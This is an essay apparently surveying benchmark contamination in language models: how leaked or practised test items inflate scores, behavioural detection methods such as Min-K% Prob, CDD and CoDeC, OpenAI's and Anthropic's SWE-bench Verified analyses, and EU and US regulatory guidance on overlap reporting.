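where L is the prediction error, C is the computing power used in training, and E is the error that would remain with unlimited computing power. C₀ and α describe how quickly the error falls. Without any copies, E was 3.594. Almost every model that had seen even one copy got below that. If the curve holds, no amount of extra training on clean text would have had the same effect as one copy of the test. That is a long extrapolation from very small models, but it does suggest that a single exposure leaves a trace well before it affects the score.

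The gains came entirely from memorization. When Schaeffer and colleagues reworded the problems, the largest model solved at most two of the 5,000, however many copies of the originals were in its training data, and it solved none when they changed the numbers. For these models, a text search would have found all the overlap that raised their scores.

This seems to contradict the MuSR result, in which rewritten copies worked as well as exact ones and the benefit extended to unseen items. The most likely explanation is that the models differ in ability. A model that can solve almost no mathematics problems can only memorise, while a model with seven billion parameters or more can learn how a type of puzzle works. Frontier models are far more capable than either group, so I expect paraphrases to matter more for them than the MATH experiment suggests.

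Later training could also undo the effect. Schaeffer and colleagues continued pretraining some models on up to 16 times as much text, all of it new. This reduced the prediction error on MATH for lightly contaminated models but increased it for heavily contaminated ones, because the new text diluted the copies. The turning point was 32 copies for the smallest model but only one for a model with 93 million parameters. Fine-tuning on MATH's training problems helped models that had seen fewer than ten copies, though it hurt the heavily contaminated ones.

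A model that had seen 1,000 copies lost its whole advantage when it was tested at a sampling temperature of 1, which makes a model choose its words more randomly than the usual setting of 0. Apparently, one wrong word was enough to stop it from reproducing the memorised solution.

A typical overlap percentage counts a test item once, whether it appeared in the training data once or 1,000 times, and whether it appeared early or late in training. Two models with the same percentage could therefore have gained very different amounts from the overlap.

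### Pretraining is only one of the places to look

Test material can also come from sources other than scraped web pages. Midtraining data often includes curated collections of questions and answers. Fine-tuning examples may be rewritten test items. Reinforcement learning needs tasks with answers that a program can check, and benchmarks are a convenient source of such tasks.

A search of pretraining data alone can miss test items that appear in post-training data. Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the puzzles in the ZebraLogic benchmark, with their solutions, in the data for Olmo 3 Instruct's reinforcement learning. For puzzles with grids of four by four or larger, the share was 70% or more. That dataset has only 169,000 prompts, compared with trillions of tokens of pretraining text. OpenAI left GPT-4's post-training data out of its search because it considered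 the data too small to be likely to matter. But small size alone doesn't make overlap unlikely, because developers pick such data to improve the skills that benchmarks measure, rather than at random.

It is less clear how much the copies helped. Olmo 3 Instruct scored 18% on ZebraLogic after fine-tuning, 28.4% after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 32.9% after reinforcement learning. Spiesberger and colleagues attribute the last rise, of 4.5 points, to the copies. But the score rose 10.4 points in the previous stage, where they found no copies, so some or all of the last rise could have come from ordinary improvement.

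A report that covered only pretraining could have given a correct figure for ZebraLogic and still misled readers. Zhang and colleagues note that developers' public reports often don't describe the separate training stages, and suspect that some developers may not keep good track of them internally either. Searching all the training data is harder when a developer starts from another company's model, as Ivison and colleagues did for Tmax, because the earlier data may be unavailable.

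The later stages are at least small enough to search thoroughly. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 test items from 12 groups of benchmarks, looking for exact matches, near-duplicates and tasks with the same meaning. That is about five million pairs, which a computer can easily handle. A corpus of a billion documents would produce more than three trillion, which is why Spiesberger and colleagues had to use a sample. The comparison left out reference answers, so it could have missed a training task that gave away a solution under a different description.

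However, searching the training data cannot find every way a test influences a model. A developer might train many versions of a model and keep the one with the best benchmark score. *BAITBENCH* describes this kind of leak as one that comes through the evaluator rather than the data.

### Practice on the test task

Developers can also prepare a model for a test without using any of its questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, call this training on the test task. Their examples include adding question-and-answer data to pretraining, rewriting web text as questions and answers, and choosing a data mixture because it improves benchmark scores.

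"Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence" does not treat training on data that resembles a benchmark's task as cheating. It compares the practice to altitude training before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which gave some runners an advantage. The organisers did not ban it, and soon everyone did it. But when only one of two models has trained for a benchmark's task, their scores are still a poor guide to which is more capable.

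To measure the effect, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues compared 56 base models (models before instruction tuning) from before and after November 2023, roughly when developers began to describe such practices in their reports. With the same amount of pretraining computation, the newer models scored about 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K. They then fine-tuned every model on the same data, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The difference shrank to half a point on each benchmark and was no longer statistically significant.

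Leaked test questions could also explain why newer models did better, so the researchers varied the format. Researchers normally score ARC and HellaSwag by the probabilities that a base model assigns to the possible answers. Scored that way, the newer models had no significant lead on either benchmark. When the researchers listed the answers as options A to D, as in MMLU, the newer models led by 12 points on ARC and 11 on HellaSwag. Practice with multiple-choice questions can explain why the lead appeared only in one format, but memorised questions can't easily do so, because the questions were the same in both. The newer models' lead on MMLU also almost disappeared when the researchers removed the lettered options.

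In another experiment, they fine-tuned some of the older models on the task data but not others. This recreated the gap, at 9 points on MMLU and 22 on GSM8K, and further fine-tuning of both groups removed it. Together these experiments are strong evidence that practice explained most of the newer models' lead. But the models tested date from 2024 or earlier, and most developers now include such practice, so the differences between current models may be smaller.

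A developer can shape training data around a benchmark without copying it. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks pretraining documents by their similarity to benchmark examples. Even the highest-ranked documents were only moderately similar to the nearest example, with a cosine similarity of about 0.5. A search for copies in data selected this way might find almost nothing, and an overlap percentage would not show that the data had been chosen for its similarity to the benchmarks.

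The line between practice and copying depends partly on what the score is for. If a company wants a model to write short Python functions, it hardly matters that the training data contained thousands of similar functions. Spiesberger and colleagues concede that a model could be useful even if its generalisation were largely shallow. But a developer that cites the score as evidence of general reasoning needs the model to do well on problems unlike those in its training data. Zhang and colleagues likewise say that they ultimately want to measure generalisation, and that the idea of overlap could extend to whole tasks or subjects.

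### Equal fine-tuning and its limits

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues propose giving every model the same fine-tuning before comparing them. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) developed this into a general method in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*. They found that ordinary testing ranked models inconsistently across benchmarks. For 61 models and 24 benchmarks, the average agreement between rankings was 0.52 on Kendall's τ, where 1 means identical rankings. At that level, two benchmarks agree on which of two models is better about 76% of the time. Equal fine-tuning made the rankings more consistent.

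However, a score after fine-tuning measures a model's potential, and most people use models without fine-tuning them. According to the paper's abstract, ordinary testing is still useful for judging a model that is ready to deploy.

Suitable practice data can also be hard to find. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, note that AIME, a mathematics competition often used as a benchmark, has no official training set, and that MMLU's training set is mostly reading comprehension. They fine-tuned one small model on 1,000 examples from each of four mathematics datasets. Its accuracy on MATH-500 varied by more than 16 points depending on the dataset, so the choice of practice data could determine which model ranks first.

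Wang and Heckel's alternative deals with familiarity by training the model on the test itself, and it needs the answer to only one question. They first train the model on that question by reinforcement learning, then on the benchmark's other questions without their answers, rewarding it for agreeing with the majority answer from its own attempts. Changing the first question changed the result by less than one point. Training on the test questions does not seem to inflate the scores, which were almost the same when they trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half.

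With this method, much of the apparent benefit of specialised mathematics training disappeared. Fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B had beaten the base model by an average of 27 points, but after equal practice they were nearly level with it. The versions trained on answers from DeepSeek-R1, a stronger model, did keep their lead, which suggests that equal practice doesn't erase every difference in ability.

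Equal practice does not solve the problem of leaked answers either. If one model has memorised half the test, it may keep that advantage after both models get the same practice. In the experiments with small Qwen2.5 models, fine-tuning even brought back an advantage that had faded. Somebody still has to look for copies of test material in the training data. Equal practice also requires permission to train each model, which outsiders seldom have for the leading closed models.

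## Can overlap be judged from a model's behaviour alone?

Outsiders cannot search the training data of the leading closed models, but they can prompt the models and look for signs that the data included a particular benchmark. These behavioural tests can give strong evidence that a model was trained on some of the benchmark. They are much worse at measuring how much of it the training data included, and a negative result doesn't rule out overlap.

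### Asking a model to continue an item

The simplest check is to give a model the beginning of a test item and ask for the rest. If the model reproduces the next 50 words exactly, it almost certainly didn't guess them. The tester needs only the model's text output, so this works on closed models. In some versions, the tester names the benchmark in one prompt and leaves the name out of another, which helps separate recall from good guessing.

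If a model correctly continues a passage from a benchmark, this shows that it has seen the text, but not necessarily in the benchmark. It could have learned a SQuAD passage from Wikipedia, for example. Reproducing text that exists only in the benchmark, such as the wrong options in a multiple-choice question, is better evidence. A model that fails to continue the text may still have seen the benchmark, because it may refuse to recite the text or may have learned an answer without its wording.

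Anthropic ran a related test on Claude Mythos Preview using BrowseComp, a set of questions meant to require a web search. Without tools or extended thinking, the model still answered 24.0% correctly. In some long transcripts it had worked the answer out, so Anthropic also looked only at transcripts of up to 5,000 tokens, where 15.1% of answers were correct. Anthropic considers the 15.1% figure a better upper bound on memorisation. The bound isn't strict, since a model might fail to recall an answer unaided but recognise it in search results.

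### Looking for improbable words

A language model gives every token a probability based on the tokens before it, and text from its training data tends to get higher probabilities. Perplexity, the usual summary of these probabilities, is low when the model predicts a text well. But plain, conventional text has low perplexity whether or not it was in the training data. In *Keep Evaluation Fair*, Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026) report that DetectLeak, a perplexity test for programming benchmarks, was right only about 40–50% of the time.

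A test called Min-K% Prob looks only at the least predictable tokens. The tester computes the logarithm of each token's probability, keeps the lowest k%, and averages them:

score = sum of log p(token) over the kept tokens / number of kept tokens.

If k is 20, a 100-token mathematics problem has 20 such tokens, which may include an unusual name and the particular numbers. A model that was not trained on the problem can predict its grammar but not these details, so a high score suggests that the model has memorised the problem.

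A high score can have causes other than overlap. Models write by choosing probable tokens, so they also assign high probability to AI-written text, as Huang, Wang and colleagues confirm in *Robust Membership Inference for Large Language Models under Adversarial Generative Corruption*. A benchmark with AI-written questions could therefore be mistaken for training data even if the model was never trained on it.

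Min-K% Prob also needs the model's token probabilities for a text that the tester supplies. Anyone can get these from a model with downloadable weights, but often not from a closed one. Zhao and colleagues point out that OpenAI and Google offer token probabilities through their interfaces, but these are for text that the model generates.

### Comparing the published order with shuffled orders

Oren and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that limits the risk of a false accusation. Benchmarks usually come as a file with the items in a fixed order. A model trained on the file may learn that order and assign it a higher probability than other orders.

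The tester joins the items in their published order, computes the probability that the model gives to the whole text, and then does the same for many random orders. If b of m shuffled versions score at least as high as the published one, then

p = (b + 1) / (m + 1).

If a model assigns a higher probability to the file in its published order than in any of 99 random shuffles, the p-value is 1/100. This means that if the model never saw the file and the published order is arbitrary, the chance of this result is at most 1 in 100. This bound holds for any model, and the tester doesn't need a clean model for comparison or a threshold tuned on known leaks.

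The guarantee holds only if the order of the items is arbitrary. If the benchmark's designers sorted them by date or difficulty, a model might prefer that order without having seen the file. The guarantee also covers only false positives, so a model that shows no preference could still have seen every question on separate web pages or in a shuffled copy of the file. A significant result doesn't identify which items leaked, so nobody can use it to build a clean subset.

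### Comparing repeated answers

Contamination Detection via output Distribution, or CDD, needs only the text a model produces. It relies on the idea that a model that has memorised an answer will keep giving it, even when the tester makes its choice of words more random. The tester generates one answer at temperature 0, then 50 more at 0.8, and cuts each to 100 tokens. An answer counts as close to the first if at most five token edits would make them identical, and the score is the share of answers that are close.

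CDD had worked well on models with seven billion parameters. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, tested it on models of 70 million to 410 million parameters after deliberately fine-tuning them on test items. The table shows how often two tests correctly distinguished seen GSM8K items from unseen ones for the largest model. Guessing would score 50%. Light fine-tuning adjusted a number of parameters equal to 0.2% of the model's total, and medium fine-tuning about 6%.

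| Fine-tuning | Copies of each item | CDD | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 1 | 50% | 58% |
| Light | 10 | 51% | 78% |
| Medium | 1 | 50% | 75% |
| Medium | 10 | 92% | 100% |
| Full | 1 | 50% | 100% |
| Full | 5 | 51% | 100% |
| Full | 10 | 96% | 100% |

CDD detected nothing until the model had memorised its answers closely enough to repeat them. After light fine-tuning, the model had learned from the items, including the layout of GSM8K solutions, but it still wrote a different answer each time. Changing CDD's settings didn't help. This is a serious weakness, because a model can benefit from test items without memorising them, as Spiesberger and colleagues showed with rewritten murder mysteries.

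The perplexity results look better than they would in practice. Sela set the thresholds at whatever value worked best, so even a useless score would average about 54% on 200 examples. The 58% in the first row is therefore weak evidence. The seen and unseen items were also drawn at random from the same benchmark, and the model had seen the leaked ones very recently. Frontier models are thousands of times larger and memorise more readily, so CDD might do better on them, but a negative result would still be hard to interpret.

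### CoDeC

*Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues, 2025) introduced Contamination Detection via Context (CoDeC), which tests whether examples from a benchmark help a model predict the rest of it. Examples from a benchmark the model wasn't trained on usually help, because they show it the style and format. If the model was trained on the benchmark, the examples add little and may disrupt its recall.

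The tester computes the average log-probability of an item's tokens, puts another randomly chosen item in front of it, and computes the average again. After doing this for every item, the tester calculates

CoDeC score = items whose probability fell / all items.

If the extra example makes the model less confident on 85 of 100 items, the score is 85%. About 100 items are enough for a stable result.

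Zawalski and colleagues tried this on models with known training data. The usual measure is the AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen seen text scores higher than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 50%. CoDeC reached 99.9% at separating whole datasets, against 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. The comparison was fairly easy, though, because the unseen datasets dated from after the models' training, and many also differed from the training datasets in subject and style.

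CoDeC also detects more than leaked items. A model that Zawalski and colleagues fine-tuned on part of MMLU scored as highly contaminated on MMLU questions it had not seen. A developer who trained on a benchmark's official training split, which is legitimate, could therefore get a high score even if no test items had leaked. Zawalski and colleagues acknowledge that a high score doesn't prove a dataset was in the training corpus. Because unseen datasets with very varied items can also score as high as 60%, they recommend comparing several models on the same benchmark and treating a score above 80% as a warning.

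| Test | Sign of exposure | Access needed | Result applies to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuing an item | Exact recall | Text output | One item |
| CDD | Nearly identical answers | Text output, 51 answers per item | One item |
| Min-K% Prob | Few improbable tokens | Probabilities for supplied text | One item |
| Item order | Preference for the published order | Probabilities for supplied text | Whole benchmark |
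| CoDeC | Less confidence after an example | Probabilities for supplied text | Whole benchmark |

### The Poisoned Chalice competition

*The Poisoned Chalice of LLM Evaluation Report* (Katzy, Al-Kaswan and colleagues, 2026) describes a more demanding test of methods that judge single texts, a 2026 competition to identify which code files had been in a model's training data. The organisers took the seen files from a corpus used to train StarCoder2 and Mellum, two families of programming models, and the unseen files from a collection that excludes near copies of that corpus. They trained a simple classifier to separate the two groups by vocabulary and kept only the files it misclassified, so that entrants couldn't succeed by spotting differences in subject or date.

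The Poisoned Chalice competition allowed entrants to inspect the model's weights and internal activity, which outsiders can't do with a closed model, but most methods still did only slightly better than guessing. On StarCoder2-3B, Min-K% Prob had an AUC of 0.597 and a plain average of token probabilities had 0.594. The winner, SERSEM, reached 0.773 on StarCoder2-3B and 0.753 on Mellum, a model entrants had not seen. SERSEM gives less weight to predictable syntax and more to comments, long names and odd formatting, then combines the resulting scores with signals from inside the model. There were only two entries, so better methods may well exist.

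An AUC of 0.75 is not enough to measure overlap. Suppose that 100 of a benchmark's 1,000 items leaked, and that the scores for leaked and clean items follow two bell curves of equal width. If the tester sets the threshold to flag 5% of clean items, the test will flag 45 clean items and only about 25 leaked ones, missing the other 75. A tester who knew both error rates could correct the count of leaked items, but those rates vary between models and benchmarks.

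Leaked benchmark items may be easier to detect than the competition's files, because popular benchmarks appear on many web pages. For programming benchmarks, another clue is whether the model's code works. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned a model on half of a benchmark and trained a classifier on how its answers differed between the two halves. The classifier uses how closely the code resembles the reference solution and how many tests it passes. It found more than 65% of 108 APPS problems known to be in the training data of an earlier StarCoder model.

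Treating a model's success on a problem as a sign that it saw the problem in training can be misleading. StarCoder solved the leaked problems 4.9 times as often as the ones that had not leaked, but a stronger model will solve many problems it has never seen, often in the same way as the reference solution. The same difficulty affects the best-known disagreement about a contaminated benchmark.

### How OpenAI questioned three models about SWE-bench Verified

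OpenAI first suspected contamination in one of its own models, GPT-5.2, after it solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the hidden tests required a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description didn't ask for. GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django, the software project the task came from, had probably added this parameter around version 4.1, which is later than the version used in the task.

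OpenAI then had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about every task. GPT-5 received the task's identifier, description, reference repair and tests, and had 15 turns to change its approach and draw out what the other model had memorised. A judge model rated each reply from no contamination to strong contamination. Because GPT-5 had the answer, a second judge checked each strong case to make sure GPT-5 hadn't revealed too much. OpenAI staff then reviewed the strong examples that the company published.

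Gemini's example is the strongest of these, since its prompt contained only the task's identifier. GPT-5.2's prompt included the information that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is missing, and the obvious repair is to return early in that case. GPT-5.2 also added the reference repair's check for a missing password, which is more telling.

OpenAI didn't publish how many tasks produced strong evidence, or how often the procedure gives a false alarm on tasks that a model can't have seen. But it also ran the procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark of the same kind, and found fewer and milder cases of contamination. No model reproduced a complete repair. This suggests that the procedure doesn't find contamination everywhere.

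OpenAI's second reason for abandoning SWE-bench Verified was that some of its tasks were faulty. Engineers reviewed 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model often failed and found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned. A model that has memorised the original fix can pass such a test, while an equally good programmer who hasn't will probably fail.

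Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on the benchmark in June 2026 (R&D World, 2026), so it failed about 22 of the 500 tasks. Even if all its failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, it passed at least 59 of them. It may have remembered the solutions from training. It may also have inferred the unstated requirements from the surrounding code, or OpenAI's reviewers may have been too strict. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* cites an earlier estimate that only 5–10% of the tasks contain errors. If the figure is 5%, Mythos 5 could have passed as few as two or three faulty tasks. A useful check would be to publish models' scores on just the tasks whose tests require an unstated name.

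### Anthropic's memorisation filter

Anthropic still reported SWE-bench Verified results for Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months after OpenAI stopped reporting the benchmark. In the model's card, Anthropic acknowledged signs of memorisation in SWE-bench Verified, Multilingual and Pro, including a repair that contained the reference solution's exact helper functions. But it argued that memorisation didn't explain the model's improvement over earlier Claude models. Elsewhere in the card, however, it described Pro as having no public leakage of its solutions.

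A Claude model compared every attempted repair with the reference repair and estimated the probability that it was memorised. It looked for signs such as identical code where other solutions were possible, or the same distinctive comments, and was told to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule flagged long verbatim matches in comments. If any attempt by any of the compared models looked memorised, Anthropic removed the task for all of them. Anthropic repeated this filtering at every probability cut-off because it had no reliable way to choose one.

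| Benchmark | Mythos Preview | Claude Opus 4.6 | Lead before filtering (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 93.9% | 80.8% | 13.1 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 87.3% | 77.8% | 9.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 77.8% | 53.4% | 24.4 |

At a cut-off of 0.7, the filter removed 8–15% of each benchmark and reduced Mythos Preview's lead by at most 3.5 points. The model stayed well ahead at every cut-off, although the results became erratic when fewer than about 30 tasks remained.

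Anthropic's analysis contains no overlap figure. The closest is the 8–15%, which combines suspicions about several models, comes from a setting meant to flag too much, and is based on what the models wrote rather than on what was in their training data.

Anthropic dropped SWE-bench Verified from its September card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 without giving a reason in the SWE-bench section, and it did not build on this work.

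### Can a memorised lead survive the filter?

An objection to Anthropic's reasoning, published on philosophicalhacker.com, is that a newer model might lead at every cut-off even if its whole lead came from memory. The accompanying code, kmdupr33's *anthropic-error*, simulates this with 500 tasks. The older model solves 80% of them, and every task gets a random memorisation score between 0.05 and 0.9. The newer model also solves half of the tasks that the older one failed. These extra solutions account for its entire 10-point lead, and they are given higher memorisation scores than before.

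In the simulation, filtering hardly reduces the lead. But the code filters each model by its own scores, so a suspicious task disappears from the newer model's results and often stays in the older model's as a failure. Anthropic removed such tasks for every model. The expected leads under the two rules, calculated from the probabilities in the code, are very different:

| Cut-off | Lead with separate filters (points) | Lead with a shared filter (points) |
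|---|---|---|
| 0.9 (nothing removed) | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 0.7 | 9.4 | 4.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.2 | 2.7 |
| 0.3 | 9.0 | 0.9 |

With a shared filter, the simulated lead falls by more than half at a cut-off of 0.7 and almost disappears at 0.3. Mythos Preview's lead on SWE-bench Verified was still at least 9.6 points at 0.7, and Anthropic describes it as substantial at stricter cut-offs. The simulation therefore doesn't reproduce what Anthropic did or found, so this form of the objection fails.

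A simpler version of the problem remains if the Claude auditor can't recognise memorised solutions and gives them the same scores as genuine ones. Filtering then removes both kinds at the same rate, so the lead stays at 10 points at every cut-off, even if all of it comes from memorisation. Trying every cut-off avoids the risk of choosing a bad one, but it doesn't correct for an auditor that can't detect memorisation.

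The auditor would probably miss some cases. When GPT-5.2 remembered the `edit_only` parameter, it could have written its own code around that one fact and passed the tests without copying anything distinctive. Anthropic could measure the problem by fine-tuning a model on half of the reference repairs and counting how many of the resulting solutions the auditor flags.

### Does the filter select on success?

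The tasks that Anthropic's filter removed are also likely to be ones that at least one model solved, whether from memory or by good programming, because a repair that closely resembles the reference repair will usually pass the tests.

Suppose that Mythos Preview solves 470 of 500 tasks and Opus 4.6 solves 404 of them, a lead of 13.2 points. The filter removes 50 tasks, 30 solved by both models and 20 solved only by Mythos Preview. The scores become 420/450, or 93.3%, and 374/450, or 83.1%. The lead falls by 3 points to 10.2, similar to the change Anthropic reported. These scores would be the same whether Mythos Preview had memorised those 20 repairs or had worked them out and written them in the most natural way.

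This selection makes Anthropic's main argument somewhat stronger, because removing tasks that only Mythos Preview solved can only reduce its lead. It also means the reduction doesn't measure how much memorisation helped. The effect looks too large if the auditor flags solutions that weren't memorised, and too small if it misses some that were.

The two companies were also answering different questions. Anthropic asked whether memorization explained its new model's lead over its older ones, and concluded, probably correctly, that it did not. It says it also found gains on internal benchmarks that are in no training corpus, which is better evidence than the filter. OpenAI asked whether the score still measured programming ability, and had good reasons to doubt it. The new model could be much better than its predecessors and still owe some of its 93.9% score to memorization. Anthropic also didn't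 apply the filter to other companies' models, so its analysis doesn't support comparisons with them.

### When a model shows no sign of exposure

Anthropic's work on CharXiv shows how misleading a clean behavioural result could be, because the company also searched its full pretraining corpus. It chose questions with distinctive answers, looked for exact matches, and found most of the question-and-answer pairs. Its filter for benchmark images had not kept out the text.

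For the behavioural test, Anthropic altered 100 questions so that their answers changed, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview scored slightly higher on the altered questions than on the originals, which suggests that memorised answers added little. But with only 100 questions, the test could have missed an advantage of a few points from memory. It also can't detect an advantage that carries over to the altered questions, such as familiarity with the charts.

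Anthropic couldn't run the same test on MMMU-Pro because it could easily alter only a few questions, mostly about charts and figures, and these would not have represented the whole benchmark.

Anthropic found most of the CharXiv questions it searched for in Mythos Preview's training data, but an outsider who had only the model's scores might have concluded that it had not been trained on the benchmark.

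## Why have developers not agreed on one method?

Zhang and colleagues asked developers to use a common method, measuring overlap on the same benchmarks with the same tools and scripts so that readers could compare the results. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but most developers did not adopt it. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to a "lack of incentives to promote transparency".

Even the three interested companies took different approaches. Writer ran the script and published the results. Meta published its own analysis for Llama 3.1, with a window of eight tokens instead of the script's 13 and a separate threshold for each benchmark. Cohere had published no overlap analysis for its Command R model by the audit's deadline. A developer that Zhang and colleagues do not name ran an early version of the script that recorded only whether an item had any match, and they had not managed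 to repeat the search with a later version.

Weak incentives are a plausible explanation, but the researchers inferred this and don't quote any developer's reasons for declining. Most of the other explanations are also inferences, some better supported than others.

### No agreed definition of a harmful match

Researchers disagree about what to count. Zhang and colleagues take no position on which method is best. They tried weighting n-grams by frequency and found the effect too small to justify the complexity, whereas the Allen Institute for AI built its decon program around such weights. Spiesberger and colleagues count as duplicates some problems that a 13-token search could easily miss.

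Agreement on the right method is therefore unlikely soon, but developers could still adopt a convention. If they all counted 13-token matches in the same way, readers could compare the figures even if many researchers thought 13 was the wrong number. Developers could also report binary overlap, n-gram share and token share together, since all three come from the same list of matches and take little extra work to compute. Disagreement about harm helps explain why developers' methods differ, but it doesn't explain why most published nothing.

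### A careful search gives a less flattering number

A more sensitive search finds more overlap, which makes a developer look worse. Singh and colleagues found about twice as much overlap on the PIQA benchmark with a window of eight tokens as with ten, so two companies with identical training data could have reported very different figures. A company that published no overlap figure would have avoided the comparison.

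A common method would remove this penalty only if competitors used it too, because the first company to adopt a sensitive search would bear the embarrassment alone. This is an inference from the incentives, and no developer has admitted it. Some evidence also counts against it, since companies do sometimes publish unflattering findings. Meta published an estimated gain of 41 points on Big Bench Hard, and Anthropic disclosed that it had found a large fraction of MMMU-Pro's images in its training data.

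Staying silent about overlap can also hurt developers. Critics accused OpenAI of cheating with its o3 model on ARC-AGI, a benchmark of abstract puzzles, and OpenAI denied it. Zhang and colleagues argue that such accusations persist because outsiders can't settle them with behavioural tests. They expect developers to have stronger reasons to report overlap as more people ask about it. That may still happen, but Anthropic's and OpenAI's 2026 disclosures were harder to compare than the disclosures of 2024.

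### Secrecy and copyright

Developers' secrecy about training data is well documented, and OpenAI cited competition and safety as its reasons in the case of GPT-4. Developers may also fear lawsuits, though this explanation is more speculative. When Zhang and colleagues searched The Pile, the matching passages included news reports, song lyrics and lines from books. A developer that published such matches from its own corpus could give copyright holders evidence that it had trained on their work.

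An overlap percentage contains none of the training text, although it can still reveal something about it. High overlap with CNN/Daily Mail, for instance, would suggest that a developer had trained on those news sites. But almost all the developers that Zhang and colleagues dealt with were willing to provide scores for individual items if they could leave out the matching n-grams and the items' identifiers, and one was willing to share the n-grams too. Secrecy therefore doesn't explain well why companies won't publish a percentage, although it does explain why they won't open their training data.

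### Cost, records and habit

Training sets often run to several terabytes, and Zhang and colleagues identify the search for matches as the computationally demanding step. Their software loads the test n-grams into memory and reads through the corpus once, so the work grows in proportion to the size of the corpus. If one processor core can check ten megabytes a second, ten terabytes will take about 278 hours, or less than three hours with a hundred cores. That speed is an assumption, but even at a tenth of it, a hundred cores would need little more than a day, which is trivial compared with the computation used to train a large model. The computation required is a better reason for not searching by meaning, which takes far more.

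Staff time may matter more. One developer shared its n-grams, so Zhang and colleagues could calculate new scores without its help. If the protocol changed, they might have to ask the other developers again.

Poor records could also make it harder to agree on one method, since a developer can't search every training stage if it doesn't know which data it used in each. Zhang and colleagues suspect that some developers have this problem but offer no evidence from inside a company.

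Habit explains some of the variety. Alibaba followed OpenAI's approach when it built a clean subset for Qwen2, and *Overestimation in LLM Evaluation* took its threshold from PaLM. But the largest developers have changed their own methods, OpenAI between GPT-3 and GPT-4 and Meta between Llama 2 and Llama 3. They had no particular reason to switch to the same one.

### What the European Union requires

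A regulator could require one method, but the European Union has not. Its rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, with enforcement due to begin a year later, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can comply by following a voluntary code of practice or by other appropriate methods.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Transparency Chapter* (2025) includes a model documentation form, in which developers describe how they obtained and selected their "training, testing, and validation data", how much of each they have, and how they processed it. The form has no field for overlap between the training and testing data. Another field covers methods for detecting unsuitable data sources, and its examples include illegal content and personal data but not benchmark questions.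 Someone involved had probably thought of overlap, because Rishi Bommasani, who wrote the audit with Zhang and colleagues, was vice-chair of the working group responsible for the chapter.

Adding a field to the form would not necessarily inform the public, because developers provide most of the details about their data to the EU's AI Office or national authorities, only on request and under rules that protect trade secrets. The code only encourages them to consider publishing more. The form could still improve record-keeping, because developers that sign the code must document their main training stages and keep old versions of the documentation for ten years after a model's release.

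Developers must also publish a separate summary of their training data before they put a new model on the EU market, using the European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025). For models already on the market on 2 August 2025, they have until 2 August 2027, according to Mishcon de Reya's *GPAI model guidance and training data templates published by Commission* (2025). The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) describes the aim as a "common minimal baseline" for public information.

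The template standardises how developers describe their data, but not how they search it for test items. One of its purposes is to help copyright holders enforce their rights, which doesn't require overlap figures. Still, it shows that regulators can impose a uniform format on secretive companies when they have a use for the information.

The EU comes closest to addressing overlap in the code's safety chapter, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), which applies to models that could pose very large-scale risks. Signatories must ensure that their evaluations of those risks have "internal validity", meaning the results are accurate and free from methodological flaws. The glossary lists ways to demonstrate this, including "preventing use of test data in training", for example by keeping training and test splits separate and respecting canary strings.

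This does not require developers to measure overlap, because the list only gives examples and a developer could rely on others, such as large samples or repeated runs. The chapter sets no search rule or threshold, and it covers evaluations of dangers such as cyberattacks, not the mathematics and coding scores in a launch announcement.

Evaluation teams must also receive relevant training data and test sets "as appropriate", which might allow them to compare the two, but that wording can be read in many ways. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) similarly points out that the code calls for outside evaluators to have "appropriate" access to models without specifying what that means in practice.

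### American and international guidance

The United States has relied on voluntary guidance. In January 2026, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, published NIST AI 800-2, a draft on running automated benchmarks. NIST's announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes the draft as "preliminary best practices" for choosing benchmarks, running them and reporting the results. Because adoption is voluntary, a developer could ignore even a precise rule about overlap.

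NIST distinguishes "solution contamination", where an AI agent finds the answers online during a test, from benchmark data appearing in the training corpus. An evaluator can prevent solution contamination by cutting off internet access, but needs the developer's help to measure overlap with the training corpus.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the EU and the United States, built on the NIST draft in July 2026. Its *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is for outside evaluators who use existing tests. The document's advice on selecting a benchmark includes "Consider contamination risk" and a suggestion to keep the questions or answers private. It gives no window size, threshold or search procedure, which makes sense because its readers seldom have access to the training data.

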